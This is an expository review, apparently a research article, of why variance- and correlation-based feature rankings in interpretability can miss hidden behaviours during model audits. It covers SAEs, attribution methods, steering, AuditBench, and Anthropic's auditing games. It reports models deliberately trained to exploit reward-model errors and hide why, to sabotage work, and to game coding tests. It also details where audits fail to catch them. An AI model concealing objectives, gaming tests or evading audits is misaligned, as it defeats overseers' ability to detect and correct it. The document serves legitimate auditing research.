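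The gap shows up in principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. On a plot of the first two, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

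A hard feature can matter as much as an easy one even if its activations are smaller, because larger output weights can make up for the difference, as in a rescaled ReLU unit. Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller change in activations along the hard feature's direction was enough to flip the output for that feature.

### Why the easy feature dominates

One cause is learning order. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first and adding the easy one later narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

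The other cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, which spread the variance over more directions. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. With this measure, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, but remained large if it had learned both together. An auditor can't apply this correction to a language model, because it requires retraining the model and knowing in advance which inputs matter.

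### Common features, early outputs and exceptions

To test prevalence, Lampinen and colleagues used pairs of equally difficult features, one present in half of the training inputs and the other in a tenth. The rarer feature explained less variance, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. They suggest that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier.

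Part of this gap follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a share $p$ of inputs and always shifts the activations by the same distance $s$, its variance is $p(1-p)s^2$. That is $0.25s^2$ for a feature present in half of inputs, $0.09s^2$ for one in a tenth, and about $0.001s^2$ for one in a thousandth. A rare feature would explain little variance even if the network represented it at full strength whenever it occurred.

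When a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, output eight features one after another, the earlier ones generally explained more variance just before the output. Features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject, also explained more than those with two, such as singular or plural. This resembles the cardinality bias in decision trees, but it probably happens for a different reason, which is that each possible answer has its own output.

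The bias sometimes favours features that are harder or learned later. Some image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. With one common training algorithm, randomly switching off units during training eventually produced a slight bias towards hard features. An auditor therefore can't correct a ranking by marking down every simple feature by a fixed amount.

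### When variance misleads

Lampinen and colleagues discuss whether "bias" is the right word, since the differences in variance are real and affect, for example, how easily a disturbance can change an output. In their view, the error is inferring a feature's importance from its variance, even though the variance itself may be measured accurately.

This error also affects comparisons between models. One standard method treats two networks as similar if the pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. An auditor who used this method to compare a suspect model with a clean one could miss a complex computation that only the suspect model performs.

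The problem also appears in single units. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. A label based on a unit's strongest activations would probably leave out the hard feature.

Causal tests help, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to test. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another feature's contribution, making the first look like the only cause. Ignoring variance altogether would create a different problem, because most directions in the small network's last layer had no effect on its outputs. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that analysing activations is still useful, because the high-variance features do affect behaviour, but that it may give an incomplete picture.

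### What an audit could miss

A hidden behaviour may depend on several conditions, occur rarely and be learned late in training. The experiments suggest that such a behaviour could account for little variance, so methods that rank by variance or similarity could miss it. This is an inference, because the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks without hidden behaviours. Other studies test parts of this inference.

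Low-variance directions matter in language models. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) restricted the middle layers of GPT-2 to the eight directions with the most variance, which together held about 95 percent of the total. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9 percent of the variance, still tripled it to 145. Directions with far more variance than the rest probably explain part of this result.

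SAEs may leave rare features out of the dictionary. If features are the same size, each affects the training loss roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. In the artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred, so the most common feature affected the loss about 20,000 times as much as the rarest. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common, but only 43 percent when their frequencies varied this much. With the varied frequencies, every SAE design recovered almost only the most common features. Better scoring can't help with a feature that has no latent, and an auditor who filters out rarely active latents would miss even more rare features.

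The closest test in a language model is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for finding out whether a model represents a statement as true, including a probe along the first principal component. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Changing the verb tense of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

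In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components, which fits the idea that truth accounted for less variance than politics. But Canavan and colleagues used the results to infer which features were prominent and didn't measure their variance. Methods that only prompt the model also failed, so variance can't be the whole explanation. The researchers warn that auditors could miss such a failure in practice because they have no correct labels to check against.

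Frequency also affects how models represent facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as a country and its largest city, and tested whether a single linear formula could replace the model's own calculation of the answer. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, this consistently worked once the two names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. Frequency therefore seems to matter apart from learning order. However, the models also recalled rare facts less accurately, so the common and rare facts were not learned equally well.

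A feature's low importance rank can also be accurate. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that complex features in an image classifier emerged later in training and tended to matter less to its decisions.

Some auditing tools nevertheless define importance as variance. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) divides a layer's variance among named concepts, such as a patient's sex, and reports the share that none of them explains. In simulations, the tool was more accurate than seven alternatives in a network's internal layers. But the simulations also defined "true" importance as a share of variance, so they couldn't reveal this bias. The researchers point out that a large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing from the list. A small share doesn't rule this out, because a missing concept may occupy little variance.

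### Behaviours learned last

Fine-tuning comes at the end of training, but its effects can be easy to find if the auditor has the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the differences in activation over the first few tokens. These averages corresponded to words about the fine-tuning topic. Subtracting the original model's activations removes most of the variance shared by the two models, so what the model learned earlier no longer obscures the late change.

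The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unrealistic test cases.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the models' outputs instead. At each position in ordinary text, the method lists the tokens whose logits rose most during fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data, including 2:1. On models with deliberately added biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

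This avoids ranking by activation variance, but the counts are still higher for changes that show up in many contexts. A behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase may be missed entirely if the text doesn't contain the phrase. For some models, Kocher and colleagues found additional behaviours by switching to text in many languages.

### Which word gets the credit?

Scores for the words in a prompt are also biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tests six attribution methods on two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. Vanilla Gradient uses each token's gradient. Integrated Gradient averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Two more methods multiply these scores by the input. LIME and Partition SHAP hide parts of the text and measure how the prediction changes.

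The researchers first trained the classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. Since no token or position was related to the label, each position should get the highest score about equally often. The researchers trained each classifier with ten random seeds and made three comparisons.

| Comparison | What a large difference points to |
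|---|---|
| Same classifier and method, different seeds | The seed |
| One method's combined results against no preference | The classifier and method together |
| One method against the other five | The method |

Differences between distributions are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A method that always chose the first of 20 positions would differ by 0.92 from one with no preference.

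Vanilla Gradient had the clearest method-specific bias. Its position preferences differed most from those of the other methods in five of six combinations of classifier and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Its distance from no preference was 0.66, compared with 0.16 for Integrated Gradient.

Other preferences depended on the classifier. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same amount on the third, but more lexical bias (a preference for certain tokens) on all three. Position preferences also varied with the seed. The distributions over positions differed between seeds by an average of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, compared with about 0.08 expected from random choices on 1,000 test sequences.

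These differences don't prove that a score is wrong about a particular classifier. Even a classifier trained on random labels may respond more to its first token, and a high score for that token would then be correct. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that position scores in four language models hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words, which suggests that some position preferences come from the models. A method that disagrees with the other five isn't necessarily wrong either, since the five may share an error.

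### Measuring position bias on known inputs

Kamp and colleagues also tested the methods on a task that the classifiers could learn, recognising statements of cause and effect. They joined three sentences that all stated a causal relation, or three that did not, and presented them in all six possible orders, so that each sentence appeared twice in each position. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence, it should get the highest score wherever it appears, and each position should get the highest score equally often.

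With BERT, the scores were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. This bias was weaker overall with ModernBERT, though some methods still showed a position bias on causal texts. LIME's results varied least between seeds.

An auditor can run the same test on a single fixed model, using three passages that each trigger the behaviour. Deleting the passages one at a time helps show whether a bias towards late text comes from the model or the attribution method. If deleting the last passage changes the output most, whichever passage is last, the model probably does rely more on late text. If position makes no difference to the effect of deletion but the last passage still scores highest, the attribution method is the more likely source of the bias.

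Standard checks of attribution quality would not have exposed these biases. Two common checks measure how the prediction changes when the researcher keeps only the top-scoring token or removes it. Kamp and colleagues tried both on artificial data and got values close to zero for every method, including Vanilla Gradient, because the classifiers had not learned to base their predictions on any token.

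## Does a feature that tracks a behaviour also cause it?

A latent can track a behaviour closely and still have almost no effect on it. Auditors often choose latents by how their activation varies with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, 2026) show how this can go wrong with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An importance score based only on activations and answers had selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability to just 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked the example to illustrate the gap between a latent's score and its effect, so it doesn't show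 how common such cases are.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose every loaf in a baker's records contains 10 grams of salt. The records may show how flour and water affect the bread, but they can't show what 20 grams of salt would do.

Guo and colleagues prove the same for activations. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be a network's activations on two prompts, $f$ the function that turns activations into an output, and $v$ a direction at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$. Now consider

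$$f_t(x) = f(x) + t\,v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

For any number $t$, this function gives the same outputs as $f$ on both prompts, but moving one unit along $v$ changes its output by $t$ more than it changes the output of $f$. No correlation, significance test or probe based on the two prompts can rule out any value of $t$, so the effect of the edit could have any size and either sign.

More prompts help only if their activations differ in the direction of the edit. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten directions, while the activation at the last token has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Over 99.9 percent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed. Larger groups would cover more directions, but an auditor with access to the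 weights can do better by computing the gradient at a prompt, which shows how the output responds to a small edit in any direction.

### Three reasons why a probe's prediction fails

To predict an edit's effect from observation, a researcher can fit a probe that relates the output to a latent's activation, then multiply its slope by the average change in activation. The gradient gives the first-order effect, which is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that the two differ by exactly three terms:

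$$\text{probe's prediction} - \text{first-order effect} = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ appears when the response is curved. For example, a road between two villages may climb 1 metre in 100 on average but 3 in 100 at each village, with a flat stretch halfway. Similarly, a probe fits the average slope between prompts, while the effect of a small edit depends on the slope at each prompt.

The term $c$ comes from omitted variables. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent it. Similarly, the activation a probe uses may correlate with another that affects the answer, perhaps at a different token, but steering changes only the one the probe uses.

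The term $e$ matters when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose one patient takes no pills and wouldn't benefit from any, while another takes two, each of which reduces pain by one point. The average dose is one pill and the average benefit is half a point per pill. Multiplying these averages suggests that stopping the treatment would increase pain by half a point per patient, but the true average increase is one point. Ablation has this problem because it removes more from prompts where the latent is more active, while steering avoids it by making the same edit on every prompt.

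### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts, then set each one to zero by itself and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer on another 1,755 prompts. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall, counting only ablations that had an effect.

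| Model | Gradient (%) | Probe on the last token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 |

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any latent that is inactive on the last token, so its worse-than-chance score doesn't mean that it usually predicted the wrong sign. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe missed all or almost all of the first-order effect for 29 to 37 percent of the selected latents, nearly always because the latent was inactive on the last token. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens largely fixed this, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect for 16 to 54 percent of latents, depending on the model.

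The probes also overestimated the size of effects. For the latents with the steepest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of slight steering. The gradient matched that effect almost exactly, as it should for a small step. But when the researchers steered by a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for 4 to 24 percent of the latents chosen by the importance score. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65 to 74 percent.

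The researchers would also have picked different latents with a different score. They chose sets of up to ten latents by first-order effect and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating these sets changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slope. The same was true in 24 of the 28 for sets chosen by difference in average activation. The advantage of first-order effect over the original importance score was less certain.

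### Latents that detect and latents that act

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may have little to do with what the latent makes the model write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents in two Gemma models a separate score for each. The input score measures how well the words that activate a latent match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted words become when the latent is amplified. Few latents scored high on both. One latent responded strongly to "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect before the model began repeating "school". Another, for "hair", had an input score of zero but steered the model into fluent sentences about hair.

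High input scores were most common in early layers, and high output scores in late ones. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three on a separate benchmark. An auditor who chooses latents by their labels may therefore select good detectors that have little influence on the model's answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, then ranked latents once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating latents on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones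 flipped 1 percent. The probe's ranking was therefore better than chance at finding latents that affect the model's answers, but unreliable by itself.

The flips also don't mean that the shared latents control honesty, because the ablation mostly made the model say "False" more often. In a check on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model didn't become more accurate.

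### Tracing bad answers back to latents

OpenAI's earlier method first selected latents by observation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activation rose after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly affected misalignment. The ranking worked quite well, since the latent with the strongest control, which they called a "toxic persona", was tenth on the original list. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) still uses activation shifts to narrow the candidates before testing their effects. But comparing activations requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and it can miss a latent that causes the behaviour without its activation changing much.

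Dupre la Tour and Mossing's latent attribution method instead selects latents by their estimated effect, and it requires only the misaligned model to rank them.

1. Sample the model on one prompt until it gives both a bad completion and a good one.
2. Compute every latent's attribution score for the bad completion (the gradient times the activation's departure from its mean, with the sign reversed), averaged over the prompt.
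3. Do the same for the good completion and subtract its scores.
4. Average the differences over many pairs of completions and rank the latents.
5. Steer with the top latents and grade the new answers.

The subtraction removes latents that make both answers more likely. Suppose a latent for medical language scores 0.4 on the bad completion and 0.4 on the good one, while a latent for outrage scores 0.3 on the bad completion and −0.1 on the good one. After the subtraction, the medical latent scores 0 and the outrage latent scores 0.4.

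Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference from an aligned model. They did this for the model trained on inaccurate health advice, using 35 pairs of completions, and for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. They steered each misaligned model away from each latent and the aligned model towards it.

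In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could change the behaviour in either direction than the activation-difference list did, and the average change was larger. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who used other models and ordinary factual tasks. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many behaviours at once.

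The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It also had the strongest steering effect of any latent on the lists, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. It is called the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political writing and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text.

The two problems may share a cause inside the model. But the latent could also be unspecific, making almost any answer more extreme and so more likely to get a bad grade. An auditor could check this by measuring how much the latent changes unrelated behaviours. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for SAEs trained on artificial features, dividing an ablation's effect on the intended feature by its average effect on all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affects its target about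 as much as it affects the other features on average.

### Where the gradient misleads

Attribution can miss an important latent when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose the output follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a latent has raised the curve's input from 0 to 6. Returning the input to 0 would lower the output from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution predicts a drop of 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the true drop.

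Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the slope along the path between the two values. Using the slopes at 1, 3 and 5 gives an estimated drop of 0.497, which is almost exactly right. However, each component needs its own series of gradients.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a cheaper correction that also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For an edit $\delta$ to an activation, the estimated change in output becomes

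$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The researcher can apply this once or divide the edit into several steps. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
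|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |

A single correction can make the estimate worse when the edit is large, as it did in Pythia-410M. In the sigmoid example, the correction would raise the estimated drop only from 0.015 to 0.059. Every method still left large errors on the factual task.

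The size of the correction relative to the original estimate can also show which scores need checking. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged components where this ratio exceeded 0.3. This caught 89 percent of the scores that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged scores were that far off. The correction also moved one GPT-2 attention head, which had the seventh-largest true effect, from 27th to 12th in the attribution ranking.

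*AtP* (2024) deals with two other ways to miss a component. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the method recalculates the attention weights instead of relying on their gradient. When positive and negative effects cancel, it randomly drops parts of the gradient calculation so they no longer cancel exactly. It also replaces random groups of low-ranked components to estimate how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

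### What a steering test can confirm

Steering shows what a latent could do to a model, which may differ from what it did in the original answer. Suppose a latent for cruelty was at its average activation when a chatbot gave a bad answer. Its attribution is zero, because attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation's difference from the mean. Yet steering with it could still make the chatbot cruel. Mean ablation on the original prompt tests whether a latent contributed to the original answer, and it is practical for a list of a hundred latents. A small effect wouldn't show that the latent was irrelevant, however, because *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that other latents may carry the same information.

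An intervention can also create an effect by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens when a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, only the second of which affects the output, and is (2, 0) on one prompt and (0, 0) on another. Replacing all of (0, 0) with (2, 0) doesn't change the output. But if the researcher transfers only the part of (2, 0) along the diagonal, (0, 0) becomes (1, 1) and the output changes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case in which replacing one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by only 8 percent.

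Even if steering with one vector changes a behaviour, other vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if later layers ignore a direction, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output, so many different vectors can steer equally well. They built vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness in two ways. The two versions often pointed in very different directions, but the steered answers got similar scores, within 0.27 standard deviations. These scores alone don't show that both vectors steer well, because two vectors that barely affect a trait would also get similar scores.

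The strength and direction of steering affect the result too. Steering too strongly can make a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each latent to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering effects vary between prompts and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

Testing latents in only one direction can miss some that protect against bad behaviour. OpenAI examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Turning up several of them restored good behaviour in the misaligned models, but turning down many of these in the original model did little harm. The strongest, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested. A search limited to latents that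 became more active after fine-tuning would have missed it.

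## What do auditing experiments show about feature rankings?

Researchers have tested auditing tools on models they trained to misbehave, so they could check whether an auditor found the right answer. Auditors sometimes succeeded using ranked latents, but simpler tools usually did as well or better. None of the experiments measured how much a biased ranking hinders an auditor.

### The auditing game of 2025

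Anthropic gave four teams of researchers the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that added chocolate to an omelette. This model had a hidden objective. Anthropic had first trained it on data describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general.

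The teams knew none of this. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data found the answer, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model prompts like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active latents. One latent was most active on training documents about reward-model errors, and those documents listed all 52 errors. Anthropic later found that a text search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The latents worked better when the search started from the chocolate omelette, because a text search for the recipe finds only other recipes.

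A researcher who browses many latents may find the right one even if it ranks thirtieth, so the game provides little evidence about how good a ranking has to be. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can replay it many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and text search were both key to finding the objective.

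A later replay suggests that the SAE's usefulness depended on what it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the earlier agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents about reward models, and failed with an SAE trained without them. They repeated the audit with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on general data. This SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the model's training data. In their reports, the agents cited latents for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. If the SAE had no clear latent for that concept, as seems likely, no ranking could have found one.

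The agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. With it, they could identify the objective without any training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But the descriptions often contain false details, so researchers have to check them by other means.

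### AuditBench

AuditBench tests tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

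The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With the default set, it could only chat with the model, and each of the other sets added one tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| Additional tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Model continues raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
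| Model writes the user's message, with many contexts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Auditor fixes the start of the answer, with many examples from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use a model's activations did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

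### How the SAE tool chose its latents

The SAE tool produced its output in four steps.

1. Run the model on 50 fixed prompts, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and record the activations at layer 50.
2. At each token, rank the latents by activation and keep the top 50.
3. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 discard latents whose labels concern punctuation, formatting or generic assistant behaviour.
4. Have it score, from 0 to 1, how well the latents at each token fit a common theme, and discard tokens that score below 0.4.

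The ranking in step 2 doesn't account for a latent's effect on the answer or its activation in the original Llama. It can therefore miss a latent that influences the answer at a modest activation, and it gives high ranks to latents that activate strongly on almost any text, including any that represent massive activations. The later filters can remove irrelevant latents, but they can't recover relevant ones that ranked 51st or lower.

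The filters may also discard real evidence. A single latent about Russia among unrelated ones would probably fail the theme test. That test also rejects latents about a model's identity or capabilities, which might be relevant to a behaviour like self-promotion. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold by trying eleven values on 12 of the models, but they used the same ranking each time.

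The SAE did help in one case. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and the agent with the SAE in 8. The SAE had listed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the SAE made no difference, a gain this large would occur by luck less than once in 100 comparisons. But AuditBench allows 56 such comparisons for the SAE alone, and Sheshadri and colleagues picked this one as an illustration. The link between the latents and the agent's questions is therefore better evidence that the SAE helped than the success counts are. The model was also one of the 12 used to tune the tools, and agents with three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

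### Why useful evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent identify the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. A helper model that writes many prompts for the agent largely solves this problem.

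Noisy output can also send an agent after false leads. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated those confessions. On the models where activation-based tools did best, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

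Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool listed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following it up.

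It is hard to judge a ranking by an agent's success, because success also depends on how the agent uses the ranking. A better ranking may not help an agent that ignores or misreads it. A biased ranking may do harm out of proportion to its errors if the agent uses its limited budget on the top few latents.

### Rankings in other test models

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a ranking rule. They trained twelve versions of a small Gemma model either to favour Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. They ranked each version's latents by raw activation and by the rise in activation over the original model, and kept up to 150 from each ranking. A language model then judged what share of the latents had labels related to the hidden behaviour. They estimated the share expected by chance by applying the judge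 for one behaviour to models trained for the other.

On prompts unrelated to either behaviour, ranking latents by rise in activation produced a score above the 95th percentile of the chance scores for only one of the twelve versions (6.2 percent, against a threshold of 5.7 percent). With twelve independent tests, at least one would pass this threshold 46 percent of the time even if none of the lists contained a real signal.

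On prompts about food or the military, the raw-activation ranking was misleading because the original model passed the threshold for both behaviours, although it had neither. Military prompts presumably activate latents about submarines in any model. With the ranking by rise in activation, all five submarine versions passed, but only one of the seven food versions did, and on only one of two measures. An auditor would also have to suspect the topic already to use such prompts. The estimates of chance are rough because each is based on only seven control scores. In addition, no auditor used the lists to investigate a model.

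Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave ranked latents to an auditing agent in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The agent started with ten biased answers and could request the latents with the highest activations, which the researchers had labelled using clinical texts. For the racial bias, the agent was more successful with the latents than with chat alone, and two other internal tools also improved on chat. The benefit varied with the bias, and for the age bias, steering towards honesty made the agent less successful.

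The results also varied with side effects of training. The Jacobian lens, one of the tools, translates activations into words. Among models with the racial bias, it produced more bias-related words for those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it produced fewer for those that had kept more of their chat ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a tool's success on one set of test models may not carry over to another.

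### Rankings in laboratory audits

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI compared latent attribution with activation difference by measuring how well the top latents steered the models. They did not measure whether an auditor reached a better explanation.

An exercise at Anthropic that ranked conversations instead of latents shows how averaging can hide evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent held thousands of conversations with the models and scored each one for misbehaviour. The average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur, but a human auditor identified all three, mostly by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The scores for individual conversations were nearly always right about the sabotage, but in the average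 it was outweighed by many other signs of misbehaviour, which the harmless models also showed. Attribution scores are also averages, over tokens and pairs of answers, so a latent that matters in only a few conversations could receive a low score for the same reason.

### How to isolate the effect of a biased ranking

All the audits with agents compare whole tools, so when an agent fails with an SAE, the cause could be the dictionary, the layer, the prompts, the labels, the filters, the agent or the order of the latents. Neither these experiments nor any other known experiment isolates the harm done by cardinality, correlation or scale bias. Biased rankings may have harmed audits without anyone noticing, or other problems may have mattered so much that the ranking made little difference.

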